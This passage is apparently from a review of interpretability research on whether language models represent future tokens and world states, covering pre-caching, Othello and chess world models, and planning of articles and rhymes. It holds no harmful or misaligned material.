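Rofin and colleagues calculated Q for the 14,565 features that had a noticeable effect on any following token. The values vary enormously, as some examples show.

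| Q(w) | What the feature responds to, according to automatic descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | Web page code that refers to scripts and stylesheets |
| 0.011 | The article "An" |
| 0.66 | Poverty and marginalised communities |
| 757 | Colons and other punctuation |
| 1,854 | Software permissions and licence terms |
| 13,711 | Programming terms, especially in class and method definitions |

A feature for "An" would have a low value because the article strongly restricts the next word and matters little afterwards. A class definition, by contrast, affects many of the lines of code that follow it.

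Features related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure were over-represented among both the most immediate and the most delayed features. Rofin and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution to Q in each group and estimated its spread, σ, at 1.63 for these formal features and 1.23 for the others. One standard deviation from the centre therefore multiplies or divides Q by about 5.1 for formal features and 3.4 for the others.

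The grouping relied on one language model's descriptions of the features and another's judgement of those descriptions. A second test added each feature to the model's states while the model wrote short texts without a prompt, so it did not depend on the descriptions. Adding features with a high Q led to more code and punctuation than average, but adding features with a low Q did not, so the evidence is stronger for delayed features.

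Rofin and colleagues relate the result to the idea that pre-caching helps with formal procedures, such as tracking the structure of a program. But Q can also be high because the next token is easy to predict. If a line of code can continue in only one way, deleting almost any feature leaves the next prediction unchanged, so the denominator is close to zero and Q becomes very large. Code and licence texts contain many such tokens, and averaging Q over several texts lets a single text dominate. Comparing features at equally predictable tokens would show how much of the pattern remains.

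### Does looking ahead come from breadcrumbs?

Researchers can predict later tokens from a model's present state. If this is mainly because of pre-caching, the features most useful for such predictions should have a high Q. To test this, Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps that take Gemma's layer-15 state at one position and use the model's own output layer to predict a token up to five places beyond the next one. They identified the directions in the state that each map relied on most and measured how closely each feature's direction matched them.

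The correlation between this match and Q was negative at every distance, so Rofin and colleagues attribute look-ahead to breadcrumbs rather than implicit planning.

For ordinary text and short distances, the evidence favours breadcrumbs. It is weaker evidence about planning, because a linear map trained on a broad mix of text learns only what predicts later tokens on average. Planning may be rare, and a few exceptions would barely change a correlation over thousands of features.

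In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) show how much an average over general text can miss. They trained linear probes on large models from three families. On general text, the probes predicted the token eight positions ahead about as well as guesses based on word frequency alone. When the models were completing rhyming couplets, probes at the end of the first line predicted the last word of the second line far better, although it came eight tokens later on average. This doesn't show that the model uses the rhyme information at that point, but probes trained on general text wouldn't have found it.

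A more basic problem with using Q to test for planning is that a model that plans a later word may already be choosing the next word to fit it. In Hanna and Ameisen's example about financial records, a representation of "accountant" in Qwen-3 14B makes the model more likely to write "an". Deleting that representation changes the immediate prediction, which lowers Q and makes the feature look direct. If plans typically shape the next word like this, planning could contribute to the negative correlation between Q and look-ahead.

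*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports direct evidence of planning in Gemma 2 2B as well. The researchers looked for features that represent a later token and suppressed them while the model was writing. They counted a case as planning only if suppressing the features changed the next token and at least one token on the way to the later one, and removed the later token from the output. Of 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version could solve, they classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the rest unclassified. The same method also found planning in the base model on many of the 13 tasks.

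In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for this "1" was already active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. The "1" came eight tokens after the comma, farther ahead than Rofin and colleagues' linear maps reach. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and it never wrote the "1".

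## Board positions in models trained on game moves

Othello has become a standard test of what next-token training leads a model to represent, because researchers can work out which features the next token requires. The game starts with two black and two white discs in the middle of an eight-by-eight board. Players take turns placing a disc on an empty square. A move is legal only if it traps one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

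The model receives only the squares, in the order in which the players filled them. Nothing in its input gives the rules, the colours of the discs or which squares are neighbours. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes such games with two functions:

new board = U(move, old board)

legal moves = V(board)

If a program picks each move at random from the legal ones, the board affects the next token only through V, and many details of the board make no difference to V. Suppose a row reads empty, white, white, black, and Black is to move. Black can trap both white discs by playing on the empty square. That move would trap nothing in the row if the first white disc were black, but it would still trap one disc, and so still be legal, if only the second were black. The second disc's colour is therefore not needed at this turn, unless it matters in another line.

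### Finding the board inside the model

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed using games to test whether a language model keeps track of a world, and did so by prompting models with chess moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for the board in a model's internal states. They trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games. Its top predicted move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. When they left out every training game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, the error rate rose only to 0.02 percent, so the model had not simply memorised games.

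Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty had error rates above 20 percent. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7 percent, but on an untrained network their error never fell below about 25 percent. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not linearly.

Earlier linear probes had been trained to predict whether a disc was black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained them to predict whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and accuracy rose from about 75 to 99.6 percent. Whether a disc is black depends on whose disc it is and on whether Black is to move, and a linear probe can't combine these two facts, just as it can't tell whether two bits differ.

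Working out which squares are filled is simple, because a square outside the centre is empty until its token appears. Attention heads in the first layer can do this by reading the earlier moves, and after this step a probe could tell filled squares from empty ones with 98.9 percent accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which is consistent with the model representing each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent.

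Both teams also showed that the model uses the board it represents, by editing that board and checking how the predicted moves changed. In 1,000 positions, Li and colleagues adjusted the model's internal states until their probe read a different colour for one disc. They then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced errors from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding the "own" or "opposing" direction to the residual stream.

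Li and colleagues used the same edits to measure how much each square contributed to the model's top move. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In a second model, trained on about 112,000 games by tournament players, many other squares mattered too. Good moves depend on more of the board than legal moves do, so the squares a model needs depend on its training data as well as on the rules. The second model represented the board less accurately, however, perhaps because it was trained on far fewer games.

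*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account of these models as a two-step procedure, in which the model updates the board and then computes the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found this account incomplete. From about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and the probes became less accurate towards the end of the game. By then, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed the predictions as expected at this stage, which suggests that the model combines more than one method.

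### Chess

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found that a model trained on 16 million human chess games represents the state of the board. Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares, compared with 74.7 percent in a model with random weights. Karvonen then deleted a piece from the model's internal board, choosing one the model was about to move. The share of its moves that were legal without that piece rose from 40.5 to 92.0 percent. The model also represented the players' skill, but this helps predict their next moves, so it doesn't go beyond what next-token prediction needs.

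A model that almost always plays legally can still be provoked into an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and had them play against opponents that chose legal moves designed to provoke an illegal reply. Every model made at least one illegal move. Even a model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97 percent of games against the most effective opponent. This test is much harder than one that measures average accuracy, because a single illegal move in a game counts as failure.

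Another opponent chose the moves after which the board that a probe decoded from the model had the most errors. The same model made an illegal move in 54 percent of games against this opponent, compared with 67 percent against one that moved at random. If the model had relied on the decoded board, one would expect the random opponent to cause fewer illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models this board plays no causal role in predicting the next token. However, their probes used only the last layer, where a board may be left over from earlier computation. Karvonen's edits are better evidence about whether a model uses its board, though they concern a different model.

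### Boards with the same legal moves

A program can almost always choose legal moves without any information about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. Players can drop a disc into any column that isn't full, so a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

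Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. In the compression test, two different games lead to the same board, and the model should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, two games lead to different boards. If a continuation is legal on one board but not the other, the model should accept it only after the game that led to the board where it is legal. They count a move as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1 percent.

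They applied the tests to the two models from Li and colleagues. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Tournament | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of the true distinctions that it makes. The tournament model's score of zero overstates its failure, because a single mismatch among 30 sampled continuations is enough to fail a pair of games. A move with a probability of 1.1 percent after one game and 0.9 percent after the other counts as a mismatch. Balogh and Jelasity object to this reliance on a threshold.

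Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem with another test, in which they replaced 10 percent of a model's moves with random legal ones and let it continue. The model trained on tournament games finished only 5 percent of its games without an illegal move, compared with 97 percent for the model trained on random games. The random-game model did very well on every test, which supports the claim that it represents the board coherently.

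Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They tested which distinctions a trained model carries over to a new task. They made 100 small datasets that gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. If the model generalises by board, a fine-tuned copy should give the same prediction for two move orders that lead to the same board, and often different predictions for different boards.

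Vafa and colleagues tested how well a transformer could tell boards apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.625 when the boards had different legal next moves, but only 0.458 when the legal moves were the same. The four other architectures they tested showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to write out the whole board, it often got some discs wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. They conclude that such models often recover just "enough of" the board to calculate the legal moves.

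The model may still represent the rest of the board. In the same study, the transformer learned to tell which colour had more discs with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for a copy without Othello pretraining. Every disc counts towards the majority, including those that don't affect the next move, so pretraining must have taught the model something about those too. The test with random labels shows which differences between boards are most prominent in the model. It also covered a narrow set of positions, taken from 210 openings that contain the same ten moves in different orders.

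### Why unneeded squares are harder to read

Rofin and colleagues attribute this preference to how training produces the features. They trained a smaller, six-layer Othello model on about 5 million random games. They then sorted the occupied squares by whether they were needed, meaning that flipping the disc would change the set of legal next moves. Linear probes decoded the needed squares better than the others at every layer, and the gap grew with depth, most likely because the deepest layers mainly serve the immediate prediction.

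They then measured how the direct, pre-cached and shared parts of the gradient influenced the features for these squares. A positive influence moves a feature towards its final strength. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Part of the gradient | Needed squares | Unneeded squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
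| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part clearly helps the model represent needed squares, but its influence on unneeded squares is indistinguishable from zero. Unneeded squares depend mostly on circuit sharing. A disc that doesn't affect the current move matters at other turns and in other games, and the model uses the weights it learned for tracking the disc in those cases at the current turn too. Pre-caching adds a little. The combined influence is positive for both kinds of square but clearly larger for needed ones, which would explain why the model represents the whole board but represents the parts that determine the next move better.

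The numbers come from a single training run, so the intervals don't measure variation between runs. Rofin and colleagues measured influence only for the 16 central squares and only at every fourth turn, to save computation. They also found that the balance between the direct and pre-cached parts varied a good deal during a game, and they say that firm conclusions about this would need more experiments.

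Needed and unneeded discs may also differ in ways unrelated to the next move. For example, Li and colleagues found that probes were less accurate for squares whose contents had just changed. If more of the unneeded discs had recently flipped, probes would be less accurate for them for that reason alone.

Rofin and colleagues also trained a myopic version of the model, which blocks pre-caching. The board was much harder to read from this version, as expected if pre-caching helps build it. But training was unstable, and the myopic model never predicted moves as well as the ordinary one, so generally poorer training may partly explain the difference.

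### How far the claim holds, and what carries over to language

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a representation or mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves the world's structure (a homomorphism). Othello-GPT comes close to this for random games. Its internal states encode nearly the whole board, and editing that encoded board changes its moves as the rules require. But it represents some parts of the board more weakly than others, probably the discs that don't affect the next move.

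A model can represent unneeded discs less strongly than needed ones and still represent them well. Nanda and colleagues' probe misread only 0.4 percent of squares. If unneeded discs occupied a tenth of all squares and accounted for all the errors, the probe would still have read 96 percent of those discs correctly. The gap between needed and unneeded discs may be larger in Rofin and colleagues' model, which is smaller and was trained on fewer games.

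The explanation should apply to language models better than the numbers do, because circuit sharing and pre-caching can occur in them too. If a story mentions that a woman left her keys in the kitchen, a model may still represent this during a later paragraph about the weather, but less clearly than when she starts looking for them. A probe could then fail during the weather paragraph but succeed once she starts looking. This prediction is based on the Othello results, and nobody has shown that it holds for stories.

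Several differences between games and text suggest that language models have less complete world models than models trained on game moves. An Othello board has only 64 squares, and the rules never change. Each square matters at many turns, so the model has many opportunities to learn to track it through circuit sharing, whereas a fact in a text may matter once or never. Text also resembles games played by people more than random games, because writers choose their words for a purpose. The tournament Othello model did badly, but Karvonen's chess model did well when trained on over 100 times as many human games, so the amount of data may matter more than whether people produced it.

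A model can also predict a world very accurately without learning the laws that govern it. Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). When they fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity, its predictions implied a different, incorrect law for each sample of solar systems.

The 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4, then a leading model, solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other in 79 percent of cases. The test looked only at the model's answers, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 failed to represent the possible seatings or represented them and didn't use them.

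## Later words: predictability and planning

Researchers can test a claim about later words by letting the model continue the text. If a probe predicts "York" from the model's state two tokens before the model writes it, that state contained information about the word. The reason is harder to establish, because the model may have planned the word in advance or the text may make it easy to predict.

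### Reading later tokens from one state

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured how much a single state of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, reveals about tokens after the next one. In their example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They ask whether the model's state at "in", where it is about to predict "New", also contains information about "York".

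The researchers tried four ways of reading the state. One linear map converts the state directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Another predicts the final-layer state at a later position, which the model's own output layer turns into a token. The other two methods transplant the state into a second run of GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", where it replaces the last token's state at the same layer. If the second run then writes "New York City", the transplanted state must have carried that information. One of these methods uses a fixed phrase as the prompt, and the other uses ten artificial tokens that the researchers train to bring the information out.

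The trained prompt worked best. With states from the middle layers, it matched GPT-J's own later predictions more than 48 percent of the time. A baseline that predicts tokens from how often one follows another scored 20.1 percent.

The 48 percent figure is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because much of any text is easy to predict. Of the tokens two places ahead in the test set, 64 percent were shorter than four characters and 17 percent were punctuation. As an invented example, suppose half of all later tokens are nearly certain from context, like the second half of a name, and a method correctly identifies 90 percent of those but only 6 percent of the rest. It would score 48 percent overall but reveal almost nothing about the words where the model had several plausible options.

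Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which selects for easy text. The trained prompt's accuracy on the token after that rose with the model's confidence in the next token, from 26 percent when confidence was below 30 percent to 95 percent when it was above 90 percent.

The transplant methods have a further advantage over a table of token pairs. To read the token after "New", Pal and colleagues give the second run the word "New" as well as the transplanted state, and GPT-J predicts what follows "New" far better than the table does. A stricter text baseline would be GPT-J with the same trained prompt and the word "New", but without the transplanted state.

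Even a fair measurement of how well a model's internal state predicts later tokens would not show why it does. To predict "New", the model probably already represents New York, and the same feature predicts "York" one token later. This fits the breadcrumbs hypothesis, which doesn't require the model to prepare for later tokens. The effect also fades quickly. On general text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than word frequencies did.

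### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. In forward planning, the model's internal representation of a later word or concept causes it to write that word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write a context in which the word fits.

A probe can't establish even the first condition. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the opening sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. Probes on the last token of the prompt predicted which animal would appear, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 in most layers of Llama 3 8B. They then replaced that token's states, at every layer, with states from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the other animal appeared less than 10 percent of the time, and in most cases the animal didn't change at all.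 The probed states were therefore not enough to determine the animal. The models may still have already chosen one, because the information may also have been present at earlier tokens of the prompt, which the researchers left unchanged.

The second condition limits how far information about later words can be surplus. When a planned word changes what the model writes next, it helps to determine the next token. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", for example, planning "accountant" makes the model write "an" rather than "a". The plan can be surplus only at earlier positions, before it affects the wording. The rhyme word of a couplet may have no effect on the first word of the line but a large effect on the fifth. People who write verse choose their words to reach a rhyme, so a model that predicts verse well has to guess how the line will end.

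### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested this kind of short-range planning on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 353 of which call for "a" and 105 for "an". They put one completed example before each description to show the format. All the Qwen-3 models they tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, wrote "a" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it. The two smallest models always wrote "a". In the larger models, the share of "an" cases answered correctly rose steadily with size, but only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 80 percent.

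Given the correct article, even the smaller models usually produced the expected noun. In a related task about how many animals remain after some leave, small models wrote that there "are 1 dog" left. They could do the subtraction but did not use the result to choose the verb.

To see how the models choose between "a" and "an", the researchers used transcoders, separate networks that imitate a model's feedforward networks using a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at once. They looked for features active at "is" that either raise the probability of the planned word or respond mainly to texts containing it. They set these features to zero where the model had succeeded and multiplied them by five where it had failed. Zeroing them lowered the probability of "an" where "an" was correct, and boosting them raised it considerably, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.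 Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

This pattern makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs the noun only to override it. The mid-sized models had far fewer active planning features in the "an" cases they got wrong than in those they got right, so their errors seem to come partly from failing to represent the noun early enough.

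Most of the planning features' influence on the article must pass through other features, such as those that represent saying "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested the simpler possibility that the influence is direct, because the direction for "accountant" happens to resemble the direction that the output layer maps to "an". They changed the planning features while holding all the model's other features at their original values, so that the change could reach the output only directly. The effects became much smaller, and boosting the planning features now did harm as often as it helped.

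Alternatively, the model may treat "an accountant" as one unit, like a long word made of several tokens. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same mechanism appears with "there is 1 dog", where "is 1" is an unlikely unit. But the mechanism isn't general. With the Spanish articles *el* and *la*, recall of the less common *la* never exceeded 60 percent, and few planning features were active. In ten Chinese sentences that require a particular measure word before a noun, replacing one sentence's planning features with another's produced the other sentence's measure word in 20 to 52 percent of cases, and the rate generally rose with model size.

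In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found effects on the choice between "a" and "an" in much smaller models. They studied 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked questions whose answers were nouns, such as "whale" or "elephant", and calculated the average difference between a model's states at the question mark when the answer was one noun and when it was the other. In all 23 models, adding this difference to the state made the model give the other answer more often and shifted its choice of article to match.

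These results are compatible with the Qwen-3 results, because a model can shift toward the right article and still choose the wrong one most of the time. Maar and colleagues also made success easier for small models by showing the models one example with "a" and one with "an" before every question, and by using only nouns that at least two of three small models could supply.

### Planning a rhyme

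To choose between "a" and "an", a model needs to anticipate only the word that follows. In a rhyming couplet, it can plan further ahead. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

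The change in the middle of the line makes this evidence strong. The model dropped "like a", which leads naturally to an animal, and used words that suit "habit". The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the corresponding word 70 percent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some plans. As Maar and colleagues point out, the evidence rests on a small number of examples from a closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

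Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, handled the same couplet differently. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and Nainani and colleagues found no features that met their criteria for planning at any point in the line. Features for the sound of "grab it" and for compulsion ("had to") seemed to combine at the end to produce "habit". Features for "habit" itself mattered only for the final word. The researchers call this improvisation, but they present their account as a working hypothesis about one prompt.

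Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 on 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 percent of them with a proper rhyme, or about 80 percent if matching vowels count. It usually begins the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. As the line nears its end, features that mark the approaching end direct attention back to the end of the first line. This brings forward the sound to be rhymed, which the model then uses to produce a fitting word.

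At the end of the first line, they then suppressed the features for the original sound and boosted those for a different one. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, which meets the condition for forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the altered one, and had the model finish each while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. If the earlier words in the altered line led towards that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often there, but it did so about equally often after both lines.

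The models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" became active shortly before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features while the models continued ordinary stories, the models sometimes built a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". Even the 14-billion-parameter model managed to produce the word, stay coherent and adapt the context together in only about 10 percent of cases.

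Maar and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion. For each of ten families of rhymes, they calculated a model's average state at the end of first lines in that family. They steered the model from one family to another by adding

1.5 × (average state for the new family − average state for the old family)

to the state at a single token. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the original one without steering. Gemma 2 9B, for example, had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

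To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took only the second line of a couplet, removed its last word and had the model complete it. The input no longer showed that the line belonged to a rhyme, but the models still chose a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. When a line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme family, the models completed it with a word from that family about as often as they completed ordinary lines with a word from the original one. Maar and colleagues conclude that all the models they studied plan this way, although the planning is weaker in the small ones.

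The two studies used different tests, which may explain why they disagree. Model size and family can't explain it, since both studies include Qwen-3 models of similar sizes. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it completed the line, and the steering may have been strong enough to hide any help from the wording. Their rule for finding rhyme features also misses many of them, so their edits were probably incomplete.

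The test used by Maar and colleagues could instead find planning where there is none. Words in a rhyme family can share meanings as well as sounds, as "light", "bright" and "night" do. A difference between average states could carry some of that meaning, and a line about brightness is likely to end in "light" whether or not the model planned the rhyme. Because the test removes only the last word, a model could also pass it easily with very local planning. One of their example lines ends with "the day and the night", where "night" is easy to guess from the words just before it.

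Both studies are consistent with a model that chooses its rhyme late and adjusts the last few words to fit. Maar and colleagues' own analysis of Gemma 2 9B also fits this account. They found two attention heads that attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but contributed noticeably to the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end. In four couplets, inserting these heads' steered outputs into an unsteered run reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the steering effect at a point where the two versions of the line diverged.

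### Where a model keeps the rhyme

In the experiments on open models, researchers mostly intervened at the last word of the first line, such as "wing". This is a weak test of planning, because a model that never plans could look back at that word when it needs a rhyme. Changing the model's state there would then change the rhyme, just as replacing the word would. Evidence that a model planned ahead is stronger if it comes from a later position, such as the line break.

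Ma and Rui tested both positions in 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They took pairs of prompts that differ in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the state at one position from the second prompt into the first. The table shows how often the model rhymed with the second prompt's word when they copied the states of all layers at once.

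| Model | States copied at the last word | States copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. Copying a single layer's state at the last word worked in the early layers and stopped working around layer 30, where copying at the line break began to work. Five attention heads carry the information from the last word to the line break. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads passed on, the rhyme switched 57 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent when they replaced the whole state at the best single layer.

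In the largest model of every family, however, probes predicted the coming rhyme word better at the line break than at the first word after it. So in the Qwen and Llama models, probes can find information about the rhyme at the line break, even though that position has almost no effect on the rhyme the models write.

Maar and colleagues found the same division with their steering method. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Size alone can't explain this, because a 9-billion-parameter model uses the line break while models with 12, 32 and 70 billion parameters don't. Model family alone can't explain it either, because the smaller Gemma 3 models don't use the line break. Tokenization alone is also not enough, because those smaller models split the comma and the line break into two tokens as the other Gemma models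 do, while Qwen and Llama use one. Some difference in training may be responsible, but neither study identifies it.

The line break in Gemma 3 27B may also hold less information than it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the features stood for particular words. Ma and Rui's experiment shows that the line break passes on which sound to rhyme with, but the model may still choose the word later. The experiment does not test backward planning, because the prompts included the first few words of the second line and only the final rhyme was measured. With only five pairs of prompts, the 63 percent figure has a wide 95 percent interval, from 48 to 78 percent.

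Gemma 3 27B can use either the line's last word or the line break to prepare a rhyme. When Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to only one of these, the model still rhymed and prepared for the rhyme well. It failed only when they blocked both.

### How far ahead, and how many continuations

Couplets test for planning at a fixed distance, while *Internal Planning in Language Models* measures how far ahead models plan. It uses models the size of the smallest GPT-3 (about 125 million parameters), trained on artificial tasks. It compares a short code for the model's computation on the whole prompt with a code for each token the model then writes, to see how much the prompt's code reveals about each later choice.

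For sentences from an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens, and a model with 300 million parameters showed the same rapid decline. The path-finding models had to write a route between two points in a small graph. For four-point routes, where the first and last points are fixed, the codes contained more information about the third point than about the second, possibly because the model works backwards from the goal.

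Each graph also had two correct routes and one decoy, which shared no middle points. When a model had written one correct route, the states from the prompt still contained information about the other. They contained 7.60 times as much information about the unused correct route as about the decoy for short routes, and 1.45 times as much for routes of six points. The models wrote a correct route in 92 percent of cases for short routes and 60 percent for six-point routes. These models had ordinary next-token training, which fails on the path-finding task with separate arms but evidently not on these graphs. Training on several tokens at once gave ratios of 6.29 for short routes and 1.82 for six-point routes.

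The decoy's links also appear in the prompt, so storing the graph can't by itself explain the ratio. The ratio doesn't require deliberation between two plans, either. If both routes are acceptable answers, an accurate predictor should divide its probability between their first steps, so it needs information about both. Information about the second route seems unnecessary once the model is writing the first, but it was needed to predict the first step. The ratios also don't show how much information there was, since a ratio of 7.60 could come from two very small amounts. The study didn't alter the states, so it doesn't show that the models use what they retain about the second route.

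### Does planning grow with scale?

The best evidence that planning improves with scale comes from the choice between "a" and "an". In the Qwen-3 family, recall of "an" rose from zero to above 80 percent between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and the features responsible became active more reliably. When the models wrote couplets, the larger ones were also easier to steer to a new rhyme. Backward planning remained weak at every size, and Hanna and Ameisen conclude that forward planning develops first. Their experiments on internal features stop at 14 billion parameters because they had no transcoders for the 32-billion model.

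The scores that Maar and colleagues report for models with up to 32 billion parameters generally rise with size too. Larger models may score higher partly because they rhyme better. All the measures correlate with how often a model rhymes, and a model that can't rhyme will show no preparation for a rhyme. When they looked only at cases where the model rhymed reliably, the measures correlated less closely with each other, and earlier preparation did not necessarily go with better rhymes.

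Llama 3 70B is the only model above 32 billion parameters in these studies, and it uses the last word of the first line as the 3-billion and 8-billion Llama models do. So the claim that planning grows with scale holds for short-range agreement in small and medium-sized models. For longer plans, the evidence is a few upward trends and one exception, Gemma 3 27B, which doesn't fit the pattern of planning increasing with size.

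All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and today's leading models are far more capable. The filler-token experiments on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 show that much larger models can compute results well before they write them. But those experiments concern intermediate steps of a calculation and don't test whether a word chosen in advance shapes the words leading up to it.

Training methods may matter as much as size. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to plan, because it supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have written "a". In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own words, so a badly chosen article can spoil the rest of the sentence. The closest test so far compares models before and after instruction tuning, which may or may not include reinforcement learning, and the results are mixed. Tuned models generally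 scored higher on Maar and colleagues' measures of planning in couplets, but they also rhymed better. In Qwen-3, the untuned models were slightly better at choosing "an", and the tuned ones were much better at choosing "is". On programming tasks, Nainani and colleagues found that the untuned Gemma 2 2B consistently solved the problems that its tuned version solves by improvising, but did less well on those that involve planning. The untuned model still planned in some of these, so they conclude that tuning refines an ability that pretraining already produced.

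## Attributes of the prompt and of the answer to come

A model's states at the end of a prompt can reveal properties of a whole text as well as particular later words. Some of these properties describe the prompt, such as its topic, the difficulty of its question, or the apparent age or education of the user. Others describe an answer the model hasn't begun to write, such as its length, the option it will finally choose, whether it will be correct, and whether it will be a refusal.

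The first token of a reply seldom depends on these attributes. If a user asks why oceans are important, a model may begin with "The oceans" whether the user is twelve or fifty, whether the reply will run to 100 words or 500, and whether it will contain a mistake. The attributes start to matter later, when the model chooses between a simple word and a technical one, or between stopping and adding another paragraph. Refusals are the main exception, because many open with a stock phrase, so the first token depends on whether the model is going to refuse.

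Attributes of the prompt help determine attributes of the answer. Hard questions, for example, tend to get long answers that are often wrong. A probe that seems to detect an attribute of the coming answer may therefore only be detecting an attribute of the question, such as its difficulty.

### What models encode about the user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes linear probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the states of Meta's open chat model Llama-2-Chat 13B. Trained on thousands of synthetic conversations, the probes reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a text baseline using only short sequences of words scored 0.92 to 0.98 on the same conversations. The conversations were role-plays designed to reveal the attribute, so the baseline could identify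 it from the wording. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users.

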